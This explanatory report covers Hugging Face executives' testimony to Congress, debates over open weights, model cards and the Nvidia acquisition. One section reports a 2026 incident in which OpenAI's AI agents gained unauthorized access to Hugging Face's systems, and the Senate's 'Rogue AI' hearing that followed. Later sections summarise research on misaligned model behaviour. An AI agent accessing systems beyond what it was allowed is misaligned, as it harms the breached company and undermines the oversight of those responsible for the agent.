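# Hugging Face's leaders before the US Congress and at the international AI summits

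## Who spoke for Hugging Face, where and in what capacity

Hugging Face is a US company that runs the most widely used platform for sharing artificial intelligence (AI) models and datasets. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, testified before the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives on June 22, 2023. Its chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 17, 2024. Between the two hearings, the British government listed the company as a confirmed attendee of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first in a series of international meetings on advanced AI.

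Only Delangue testified as the company's representative. The Senate listed Mitchell by her former job at Google, and she told the senators she was there as a researcher. Her testimony is therefore weaker evidence of company policy than his.

### The company and the two witnesses

Delangue, who is French, founded Hugging Face in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. He told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that he had moved to the United States ten years before the hearing, "barely speaking English", and could not have created the company anywhere else (official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In his written testimony, Delangue (2023) described the company's mission as democratizing good machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

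The platform works much like a public archive, where users upload models, datasets and applications for others to download or try out. A model here is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, adjusted through training so that a program can do tasks such as translating a sentence or labeling a photograph. A dataset is a collection of text, images or other material for training and testing models. An application is a small program, usually running in a web browser, that lets people use a model without installing it. Delangue's examples at the hearing included speech recognition from lip movements, for people with hearing disabilities, and translation tools for languages with few digital resources.

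In June 2023 he said the platform had more than 200,000 open models, 50,000 open datasets and 100,000 applications, with 5,000 of the models added in the previous week. Jensen Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and 18 million users. Huang runs the chip maker Nvidia, which had just agreed to buy the company. By these figures, the number of models grew to fifteen times its 2023 level in a little over three years, though a count of uploads doesn't measure how many are used.

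Most of this material comes from other people and firms, although Hugging Face also trains some models itself. Delangue was speaking mainly for a distributor whose business benefits when developers share their work. Shahin Farshchi, another of the hearing's five witnesses, also had a financial interest in the company. He was a partner at Lux Capital, the venture capital firm that had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, and he cited the company in his testimony as one of Lux's investments. Both men's interests were public, and neither makes their arguments wrong, but Farshchi's praise for Hugging Face does not count as independent support.

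Mitchell came to policy from engineering. In *Oversight of AI*, Mitchell (2024) recounted how in 2015 she showed a system she had built a series of photographs of a massive explosion at an oil storage terminal, which had wounded dozens of people, and the system commented on how great they were. She attributed the error to a bias towards positive sentiment in the training data. The following year she joined Google, where she started the Ethical AI team and hired the researcher Timnit Gebru to co-lead it. With colleagues, she introduced model cards, documents published with a model that describe its intended uses, limits, risks and test results, including results for different groups of people. She later moved to Hugging Face, where, she wrote, she was for the first time "permitted to study" how the AI world she knew connected to policy.

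### Open science, open weights, open-source AI and gated access

Open science means publishing research papers, methods and data so that others can check and build on them. Delangue's first example was "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Google's competitors read the paper and built on it.

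A developer that releases open weights lets people download a trained model's numerical parameters, with or without the training data and code. One example mentioned at the same hearing was MPT-7B, a language model from the start-up MosaicML. Farshchi contrasted Mosaic's models, which customers receive whole, with OpenAI's, which they reach through an application programming interface, according to House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology records. A customer using the interface sends each request to the developer's computers, while a customer who has the whole model can run it privately and keep its data to itself.

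Open-source AI is AI that anyone may use, study, change and share. People in the field disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to qualify. OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, meets even a demanding standard because the institute published the training data and code along with the weights. Many models that politicians and executives call "open source" come with weights and little else, so the phrase in a transcript often covers both kinds of model.

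Gated access means making a model or dataset available only to users who meet stated conditions. A model with open weights can still be gated. Meta released the weights of its language model Llama 2 in 2023, but users had to share contact details and accept Meta's licence before downloading them from Hugging Face.

### How a congressional hearing works

A committee chooses a subject and invites witnesses, who can usually decline, although the committee can subpoena them. Each witness files written testimony (Mitchell's ran to 20 pages) and gives an oral statement of about five minutes. Committee members then take turns asking questions. After the hearing they can send more questions, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript.

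Delangue went through all of these stages. His written statement fills about five pages of the House record, and the section with his answers to later questions fills about seven. The appendix has such answers from four of the five witnesses, all but Rumman Chowdhury, then a responsible AI fellow at Harvard.

Members of Congress also consult experts at panels, roundtables and forums. What was said there is harder to reconstruct, because there is often no public transcript and the main evidence is whatever statements guests chose to publish.

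### The appearances on record

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) page has the official witness list for Mitchell's hearing. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees for Bletchley Park. The source for the less formal events in Washington is a list that Mitchell attached to her own testimony.

| Date | Event | Person | Listed capacity | Type of source |
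| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 22, 2023 | House Science Committee hearing on AI and the national interest | Clément Delangue | "Co-founder & CEO, HuggingFace" | Official transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology |
| July 26, 2023 | House Democratic Caucus AI Policy Panel | Margaret Mitchell | None given | Witness's own list, Mitchell |
| November 1, 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forum on "High Impact AI" | Margaret Mitchell | None given | Witness's own list, Mitchell |
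| November 1–2, 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | No person named | Hugging Face, as an organisation | Official attendee list, UK government |
| February 14–15, 2024 | Presentation to the Congressional AI Caucus | Margaret Mitchell | None given | Witness's own list, Mitchell |
| February 15, 2024 | Congressional AI Academic Roundtable | Margaret Mitchell | None given | Witness's own list, Mitchell |
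| September 17, 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" | Margaret Mitchell | "Former Staff Research Scientist, Google AI" | Official witness list, Senate Judiciary Committee |

The title of the 2024 hearing probably explains why Mitchell was listed by a former job. The subcommittee wanted people who had worked inside large AI developers, and it also listed William Saunders by his former job, at OpenAI. Helen Toner and David Evan Harris, however, appear under the posts they held at the time. Mitchell opened her written testimony by saying that she was there "in my capacity as an artificial intelligence researcher and computer scientist". She mentioned her Hugging Face post two pages later, at the end of an account of her career.

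Mitchell's testimony is best described as that of an expert who worked at Hugging Face but did not claim to speak for it. She did refer readers to the company's guide to writing model cards and to its 2022 submission on the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power and data.

The Bletchley entry is weaker evidence. The UK government last updated its list on October 31, 2023, the day before the summit opened, and named only governments and organisations. We can infer that the organisers expected someone from Hugging Face, but not whom. Mitchell probably did not attend, at least on the first day, because she dates her Senate Insight Forum statement to November 1 too.

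The Insight Forums were meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened with a bipartisan group of senators. In 2024 the group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it. Congress has done little to follow up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Mitchell's list covers only her own appearances, so it doesn't show whether Delangue attended the first forum, in September 2023. Unless an attendance record shows that he did, the June 2023 hearing is the only appearance before Congress that can safely be attributed to him.

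### The Senate inquiries of 2026

Hugging Face came up in Congress again in 2026, this time as the victim of a security breach. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems. On August 10, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and its rival Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but neither reply satisfied Casar, according to his press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

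Senators from both parties then made their own requests of OpenAI. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. His letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was dated September 9, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Hawley asked the company 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He also asked for internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions, according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to immediately give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models' risks. In response to both senators, an OpenAI spokesperson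 told ABC News that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, the day before his deadline. Nobody from Hugging Face testified, though Hawley had heard Mitchell two years earlier as the senior Republican on the Judiciary subcommittee. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' official hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026), lists Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, along with the law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) also reported testimony from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation.

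The senators therefore did not hear about the breach from either company involved. Their main account came from Painter, whose organisation had examined the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Solender and Curi called that investigation incomplete and limited in scope, and Kapko reported Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had not given the investigators enough detail or resources. A Hugging Face witness could at least have described what the company's staff noticed and how the breach affected them.

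Much of the hearing concerned who should pay when an AI system causes damage. Hawley favoured making developers liable, and Ohm urged the senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many such incidents. A lawsuit over the breach had reached a California court the day before. Liu reported that the plaintiff was an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, rather than Hugging Face.

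Press coverage of the inquiries mentions no spoken or written evidence from Hugging Face, though the company may have helped the committee's staff in private. Mitchell's appearance in September 2024 is the latest known testimony to Congress by one of the company's leaders.

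## The argument that open science serves the national interest

Delangue told the House Science Committee that open science and open source were "extremely aligned with American values and interests". He gave four reasons. First, published papers and free software had made the United States the leading country in AI. Second, openness spreads the economic gains to small firms. Third, it lets outsiders inspect AI systems and offsets the power of large companies. Fourth, a set of safeguards that Hugging Face calls ethical openness can keep misuse in check. His history is mostly right and his case for outside inspection is good, but his claim about misuse was weak in 2023 and looks weaker now.

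### Open papers and the US lead

Delangue supported his account of the history with a list of papers and software, which is in the transcript of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He named the transformer paper and the papers on BERT, an early Google language model, and latent diffusion, a technique behind many image generators. He also named PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, which are free software libraries for building and training models, and two of Hugging Face's own libraries. He said that without such libraries, the United States might not be the leading country for AI.

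These examples show that open work helped the whole field, but they don't explain why one country gained the most. Researchers in Beijing could read the same papers on the same day, and the latent diffusion paper came largely from a university in Munich. Money, universities, chips and immigration presumably helped turn shared knowledge into a national lead.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, said he generally supported open source but asked Delangue how America could lead if its competitors simply copied everything. Delangue replied that the country probably wouldn't have led without open science, and that growing secrecy over the past few years was eroding its lead. When Lieu brought up patents, Delangue pointed out that the T in ChatGPT stands for "transformer", an architecture that was openly published.

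Lieu worried about products, not open research. He described an immigrant in his district who was designing a much faster chip and had come to the United States partly because its laws stop others from copying such work. Lieu said he didn't know how AI companies would make money if they had to make everything open source. He then changed the subject, so Delangue never answered.

A company can publish its methods without releasing its weights. Delangue's evidence therefore supports open science better than open weights, and Lieu's question was mostly about open weights.

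### DeepSeek and the Chinese open-weight models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and a paper on its training. That April a subcommittee of the same House committee held a hearing on what DeepSeek meant for US technological leadership, as the R Street Institute reported. Brian Babin, who in 2023 had asked how to keep research open without endangering national security, now chaired the full committee. The witnesses listed in *Transcript* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) came from three think tanks and New York University, and none came from Hugging Face.

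By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. They trail the best closed models, all of them American, by some months. This gives Lieu some support, because Chinese developers built on published American research and nearly caught up. The leading US companies have also stayed ahead while keeping their best models closed, which is hard to reconcile with Delangue's view that secrecy was causing the country to lose its lead.

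Keeping American weights private didn't stop China from producing strong models. A business that wants to run the best open-weight model on its own computers now has reason to choose a Chinese one. US limits on chip exports complicate any comparison between the two countries. The safest conclusion is that open weights give a country influence over what others build with, but that a country can lead in capability without releasing them.

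In an interview with Turing Post, Delangue objected to comparing open weights with closed services. He said it was like comparing an engine with a car, because a closed service comes with tools and may pass a request between several models. This is a fair point about benchmark scores. It also supplies part of the answer that Lieu didn't get in 2023, since a rival who copies an open model still has to build the service around it. But American companies can just as easily build their services around Chinese models, which benefits those companies but complicates an argument about national leadership.

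Hugging Face has done this itself. Early in 2025 the White House science office asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan, and in March Hugging Face (2025) sent a response signed by three of its staff, Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman. They argued that open models had caught up with closed ones and in some cases passed them. One of their main examples was OlympicCoder, a small model that they said beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at coding. (Earlier in the same document they described its advantage as one in mathematics.)

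OlympicCoder came out of Open R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek's R1, and its developers started from a model made by Alibaba, another Chinese company. The three signatories did not mention China or DeepSeek by name. OlympicCoder illustrates how quickly open work spreads, but in this case it spread from China to the United States.

### Spreading the economic gains

Delangue's economic argument is easier to accept. According to Farshchi, training a leading model from scratch cost more than $100 million in 2023. A small firm can instead download an open model, train it a little further on its own examples, and run it on rented or modest hardware. Delangue said that 15,000 small companies and other organisations were building with AI through Hugging Face. He told Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, about marble cutters who used AI to detect materials, and about print shops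 that used it to generate pictures for T-shirts.

When Lieu asked whether large language models could ever be profitable, Delangue said that most companies used smaller, specialised models. A bank's customer chatbot, for example, doesn't need to answer philosophical questions.

Use of the platform has grown a lot since then. The company reported 7 million users and 1.5 million public models in March 2025, and Huang said in September 2026 that more than 200,000 companies used it. Many firms find open models useful, but these counts don't show how much money anyone makes or saves.

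The 2025 submission partly filled that gap. It cited estimates that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value, that the average country would lose 2.2% of its GDP without open-source software, and that open source contributed €65–95 billion to Europe's GDP in 2018. These estimates come from research on ordinary software, and AI models cost far more to train and run. The first also compares the total value of existing software with its total cost, which is weak evidence of what further investment would earn. The submission also cited a survey in which 51% of companies using open-source AI tools reported a positive return, against 41% of other companies. That difference is modest, and companies with skilled engineers may be more likely both to choose open tools and to profit from AI of any kind.

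Delangue's requests to Congress followed from the economic argument. In his statement for the record, *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he asked for three things:

- More funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes voluntary technical standards. He wanted it to adapt its general framework for managing AI risks to widely used systems such as language models.
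- Support for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), with access to AI systems as well as to computing power. He also wanted resources for small businesses and start-ups doing research in the public interest.
- Detailed documentation of models, datasets and the other parts of an AI system. He offered the platform's model cards, more than 250,000 of them, as a template.

The company repeated its requests on NIST and NAIRR in 2025, when NAIRR was a pilot programme that included Hugging Face. It also asked the government to reserve some publicly funded computing for open-source projects and to give tax incentives to organisations that contribute to public datasets. Hugging Face, its investor Lux Capital and university researchers would all gain from these measures. Farshchi, a partner at Lux, also asked Congress to fund NAIRR. BLOOM, Delangue's favourite example of an open model, exists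 because its developers could train it on a French state-owned supercomputer.

### Outside audits and the BLOOM score

Delangue also argued that openness makes AI safer by letting people outside a company study its systems. His best example was watermarking, a way of marking AI-written text so that software can recognise it. A language model gives every possible next word a score, then chooses among those with high scores. Researchers at the University of Maryland changed the scores slightly so that certain words came up more often than they would by chance, in a pattern a detector could find. They needed a model whose scores they could alter, and used OPT, which Meta had released openly.

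This is evidence that access helps safety research. But anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the watermark, so the safeguard is hardest to enforce on the downloadable models that made the research possible.

His other main example was BLOOM, a language model from BigScience, a research collaboration that included Hugging Face. He told the committee that Stanford had rated BLOOM the model most compliant with the European Union's AI Act. He added in writing that BigScience was the only provider to score above 75%.

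There was no final AI Act to comply with. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, graded ten providers against a draft that the European Parliament had adopted the day before. EU negotiators did not reach political agreement on the law until December 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). The researchers gave each provider zero to four points on each of twelve requirements, as DIGIT explained, for a maximum of 48. Tech Brew (2023) and Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported these scores:

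| Model or provider | Points out of 48 | Share of maximum | Access in June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 36 | 75% | Open weights |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 27 | 56% | Closed |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 25 | 52% | Closed |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 21 | 44% | Weights for approved researchers |
| Anthropic | 7 | 15% | Closed |
| Aleph Alpha | 5 | 10% | Closed |

BLOOM did come first by a wide margin, but it scored exactly 75%, not more. The testimony's more serious error was omitting the word "draft", which made a week-old grading based on one chamber's proposal sound like a verdict under enacted law.

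The scores also do not show that openness by itself makes a model compliant. Meta had shared LLaMA's weights with researchers and still scored below Google and OpenAI. Several requirements concerned disclosure, such as reporting test results and telling users when a machine had produced a text, so a well-documented open project had an advantage. Axios reported that open models did better on transparency and closed ones better on reducing risk. BLOOM's result is therefore good evidence that an open project can be well documented, but much weaker evidence about whether such a model is safe.

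### Ethical openness and the problem of misuse

Delangue acknowledged in writing that a fully open system can attract malicious actors, but he added that a fully closed one can hide illegal or harmful data from researchers and democratic institutions. Ethical openness, the company's attempt at a middle course, combines several kinds of safeguard. Developers document their models. Gated access restricts who can get sensitive material, as does staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few people before giving it to everyone. Users help moderate what others upload, and people can choose whether their work goes into a dataset. Delangue also mentioned filters that block unsafe images and licences that forbid harmful uses.

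Most of these safeguards work on the platform but become less effective once someone has downloaded a model. A user can switch off an image filter on their own computer, and a licence is enforced only if somebody finds the offender and sues. Limits on who can download a model can also fail. Meta offered LLaMA only to approved researchers in early 2023, but within about a week its weights were circulating freely online.

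Jason Matheny, president of RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, raised the same problem at the hearing when he answered Babin's question about open research and national security. He said people were only beginning to learn how the largest models could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or disinformation. He wanted the government to require some red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm, before anyone published or open-sourced such a model, because nobody could take it back afterwards.

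Delangue added that secrecy slows the United States down more than it slows China. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Matheny, who had asked for a test before release, not permanent secrecy. A developer could finish the tests, publish the paper and still release the weights a few weeks later. Delangue himself supports staged releases out of much the same caution.

The two men may have disagreed less than it seemed. Matheny separately proposed that companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, far more than any open model of the time had used. If Congress had required red teaming at that threshold, the rule would have applied to almost nothing on Hugging Face in 2023. The disagreement would matter more today, now that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

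More recent evidence concerns tools that run on the platform itself. On July 30, 2026, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of Congress sent Delangue a letter about fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent. WIRED had published an article on the subject two days earlier. The committee asked whether the company, the person running the application, the model's developer or some other supplier was responsible for preventing misuse of Spaces, the applications that users host on Hugging Face. It also asked how a person shown in such an image could report the tool that made it, and set a deadline of August 20.

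A letter of questions doesn't show how common the abuse was. But a hosted application is the easiest case for ethical openness to handle, since Hugging Face can take it down. Community moderation also depends on someone noticing the abuse, and the person in a fake image may never have heard of the website that produced it.

### Regulating uses, and the library analogy

Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, asked Delangue how Congress could avoid rules that stifle innovation. Delangue recommended regulating particular uses in the highest-risk sectors rather than the underlying technology. He said governments treat software this way. Under this approach, regulators would set requirements for a model that helps diagnose patients or screen loan applicants, but not for a student experimenting with the same model.

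Lucas had just asked Matheny a similar question, and Matheny said that for large general-purpose models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases". This is the central difficulty with regulating uses. Such rules work well when a hospital or bank is accountable for what its system does, but badly against somebody who downloads a model to write malicious code, because that person won't apply to a regulator. A government could sensibly combine sector rules for most systems with tests before release for the few most capable ones.

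Darrell Issa, a California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on intellectual property, asked whether anyone would defend training AI on all the world's copyrighted works and calling it fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Delangue repeated others' comparison of Hugging Face to a giant library. He said society lets people borrow books because borrowing contributes to public progress, and should accept the use of copyrighted material in open science and open source for the same reason. He said private commercial use called for a different approach.

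The analogy has two problems. A library lends a copy it owns and gets it back, whereas people who download a dataset keep it. The line between public and commercial use is also blurry for open models, which Delangue had praised that morning for helping companies build products. He made a stronger point when he added that nobody can tell which copyrighted works went into a closed system. But openness solves that problem only if developers publish their training data, and many release only the weights.

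By 2025, Hugging Face's concern had shifted to data deals between publishers and the makers of closed models. In its Action Plan submission, the company warned that these deals were worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that small open developers could not afford to compete. Even if paying for data is fair to authors, it may favour the largest AI companies.

### Large companies and the sale to Nvidia

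Delangue and Farshchi agreed most in their arguments about concentration of power. Delangue said that openness lets universities, non-profits and policymakers counterbalance big private companies. Farshchi feared a concentration of resources like Standard Oil's, and complained that Google and Microsoft invested in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spend the money on the investor's computers.

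In July 2026 Delangue still held that competition, not consolidation, was essential to the industry's future (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI*, 2026). On September 3 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy his company for $12,930,300,000. The figure appears to be a joke, since its first six digits, 129303, are the hugging-face emoji's number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. Huang wrote that Delangue had approached him.

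Hugging Face's annual recurring revenue had recently passed $100 million, so the price was as much as 129 times its yearly sales. Nvidia was probably paying more for the platform's position in the industry than for its current income. Nvidia's chips are already widely used to train and run AI models, and Huang called the company the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. After the purchase, Nvidia would sell the hardware, make some of the models, and own the main platform where developers find models made by others.

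Huang promised that the platform would stay neutral. Developers would not need Nvidia's hardware to build or deploy anything through Hugging Face, and the site would keep supporting rival chips, competing cloud services and open models "from every model builder". These commitments are useful, but Huang did not say how long they would last and named nobody outside Nvidia who could enforce them. They also leave Nvidia room to favour its own products without requiring anyone to use them. It could show its own models first in search results, make its own chips the default choice, or fix problems with rival hardware more slowly.

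The US Justice Department is looking into the same worry, asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department's broader antitrust investigation of Nvidia, already years long, continues alongside the review, as Hess (2026) reported in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. The deal was still pending in late October, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. If the department lets the purchase go ahead, it could seek to make Huang's promises binding conditions.

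## The argument for documenting AI before and after release

Mitchell told the Senate in September 2024 that AI companies know too little about what they build, and that the law should require them to study and document it. Unlike Delangue's case for openness, her argument applies just as much to a company that releases nothing. Most of her argument holds up well. Its weakest part is the claim that developers can largely predict harmful behaviour from training data. Experiments since then suggest that training data is a good guide to a model's knowledge but a much poorer one to its behaviour.

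### Four gaps in how companies build AI

In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) identified four gaps. The first is the lack of a mature science of how training data shapes a model's behaviour. She wanted researchers to run ablation studies, in which they change the data under controlled conditions, record what happens, and repeat the test with larger and larger models. She thought the field had nearly forgotten these studies once it began to value the quantity of data over its quality. When Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked her to put this simply, she said that cooks know what an extra egg does to a cake, but AI developers have no such recipes.

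The second gap is measurement. Companies test their models but rarely analyse their data, and they often report results without saying which people or situations those results cover.

The third is foresight. Technology companies tend to build first and think about the consequences later, partly because of how they reward staff. Mitchell said, "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". David Evan Harris, who had worked on safety teams at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, told the senators that an acquaintance avoided such teams because their members could never show any impact.

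The fourth gap is transparency. Mitchell wanted developers to document each stage of their work, from data preparation through training and testing to deployment.

### Model cards and the foresight chart

Model cards were her attempt to work around the incentives at Google. The company rewarded launches, so she and her colleagues turned an ethical practice into something a team could launch.

A model card is supposed to change what developers do before they release a model. A team that must list the ways people will use its model has to think about those uses, and if it must report results for women and men separately, it has to run that test. Datasheets serve the same purpose for datasets, and system cards for the larger products that contain models.

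Developers write their own cards, so a careless team can leave sections vague and a dishonest one can omit a bad result. The 250,000 cards that Delangue cited to Congress show that the format is popular, but they don't establish the cards' quality. Mitchell's proposal therefore depends heavily on outside audits.

Her foresight chart helps a team decide what to test by pairing groups of people with contexts of use. The people are users and those the system affects, and each group has intended and unintended members. Unintended users include malicious ones and those the developers forgot. The people affected can include those whose data was used in training. The contexts are intended, unintended or out of scope (where the system won't work).

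Here is an invented example for a program that looks for lung cancer in hospital scans:

| Context | Intended users | Unintended users | Intended people affected | Unintended people affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended: hospital screening | Radiologists who check each result | Staff with no radiologist to consult | Patients who come for screening | Patients of a kind rare in the training scans |
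| Unintended: insurance | Radiologists advising an insurer | Insurers setting prices | Applicants who agree to a scan | Relatives who may share an inherited risk |
| Out of scope: children's scans | Program doesn't work | Program doesn't work | Program doesn't work | Program doesn't work |

The top right cell shows the team that it should test the program separately on patients who were rare in the training data. The chart can't reveal a use nobody on the team imagines, but it makes it harder to forget a whole category. Mitchell offered the chart as an answer to companies that say they can't predict how AI will behave and so must release it to find out.

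### Why results need splitting by group

Mitchell also used cancer detection to explain why a single score can mislead. Her testimony contained no figures, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose the program screens 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 50 in each group have cancer.

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 5 | 25 |
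| False alarms | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Precision | 75% | 50% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% | 96% |

Recall is the share of real cancers that the program finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Accuracy is the share of all its results, positive and negative, that are correct.

The program has higher accuracy and precision for women, but it misses four times as many cancers in women as in men. Only recall, calculated separately for each sex, shows this clearly. Accuracy is especially uninformative when a disease is rare. A program that told all 2,000 people they were healthy would be 95% accurate but would find no cancers.

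The right measure depends on the harm a mistake would do. In screening, a missed cancer may kill someone, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan, so recall matters most. If doctors operated based on the result alone, precision would matter much more. Mitchell asked Congress to require whichever measures suit the task rather than write "accuracy" into law.

Precision also changes with the population. If only 5 in 1,000 women had cancer, the same program would find three of them and still raise about ten false alarms, so its precision would fall from 75% to under 25%. A useful model card therefore has to include a description of the people the developers tested.

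The same argument applies to misbehaviour more generally. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, or behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want, in eight open-weight models after further training on thirteen datasets. It found that two models with the same overall rate of such behaviour could misbehave in entirely different ways.

### Transparency without open release

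Mitchell accepted that companies could show private or commercially sensitive material to accredited outsiders under a non-disclosure agreement instead of publishing it, much as they open their accounts to financial auditors. A company could therefore comply fully without releasing its model weights, and releasing them with an empty model card would not be enough.

She warned legislators that companies can confuse the issue in two ways. When asked about training data, a company may talk about the problems of publishing it, although confidential disclosure would avoid most of them. It may also claim to be open about "training data" when it means only the fine-tuning data, which developers use to adapt a model already trained on a far larger collection.

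She preferred rules that set what companies must show, rather than how they must work. She told Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, that a ban on inferring people's gender might prevent a developer from checking whether a model discriminates by gender. A requirement to demonstrate fairness would let the developer choose the method.

A drawback of confidential disclosure is that the public must trust auditors whose evidence it can't see. In *Written testimony*, Toner (2024) proposed a federal authority to license auditors, which would help. Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, served on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

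Mitchell also asked for more money for NIST and continued support for NAIRR. She wanted creators to receive credit and payment when developers use their work, and people harmed by AI to have a way to seek redress. She wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and a government-backed body they could approach, comparable to the Securities and Exchange Commission in finance. She called existing protections "virtually meaningless", because most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason and then deny retaliating.

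### What the senators asked

Blumenthal introduced Mitchell as appearing in her personal capacity, according to Hendrix's (2024) transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked her whether the government had enough expertise to regulate AI. She thought it could hire the right people, although technology companies were offering them "million dollar packages". She suggested that officials bound by confidentiality could work inside companies or audit them.

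Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about journalism. Mitchell said that models trained on old articles can only produce text about the past, and that editors may accept machine-written text too readily. She thought journalists should at least be paid when their work is used as training data.

Padilla asked about OpenAI and Anthropic's agreement to let the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, test their models before and after release. Mitchell welcomed it as a check on companies' claims but worried that someone might pose as a researcher to misuse that kind of access.

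In an awkward exchange about Hugging Face, Blumenthal cited a December 2023 Stanford report that had found thousands of known images of child sexual abuse in AI training datasets. Mitchell asked for a lawful way to examine what datasets contain. She also suggested that the government help Common Crawl, whose web archive many developers use, to check its data before release.

Harris then said that Hugging Face still hosted copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on such material, after the company Runway removed its own copy. He said he didn't expect Mitchell to answer for her employer. She replied that she hadn't known and would like to follow up. She added that trying to identify such images probably breaks several laws, which makes it hard to check for them.

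If Harris was right, this is a serious problem for her approach, because documentation prevents harm only if someone has the duty and power to act on it. Researchers had documented the contents of the data nine months earlier, and copies of the model were still available.

### Can developers predict behaviour from training data?

Mitchell wrote that if training data contains hacking instructions or discriminatory views, we can reasonably expect a model to produce the same. Few researchers would dispute that, but a safety argument also depends on the converse, that a model won't do what isn't in its training data. Although Mitchell acknowledged disagreement on this point, she wrote that even existential harms, such as an AI activating weapons while lying about it, were most likely when the data contained something similar.

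The evidence on filtering is fairly encouraging for knowledge and skills. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered harmful material out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted regaining the missing abilities through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens, or fragments of text. Filtering may also work better as models grow. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found in 2026 that it removed more of the targeted ability from larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. All of these models are small by today's standards.

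One experiment also supports Mitchell's claim about dangerous behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models on about 550 billion tokens and measured how often they chose misaligned actions in test questions. Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems, about 1% of the total, raised the rate from 45% to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved ones cut it to 9%. This suggests Mitchell was right to stress choosing data for what a model should learn, since good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones.

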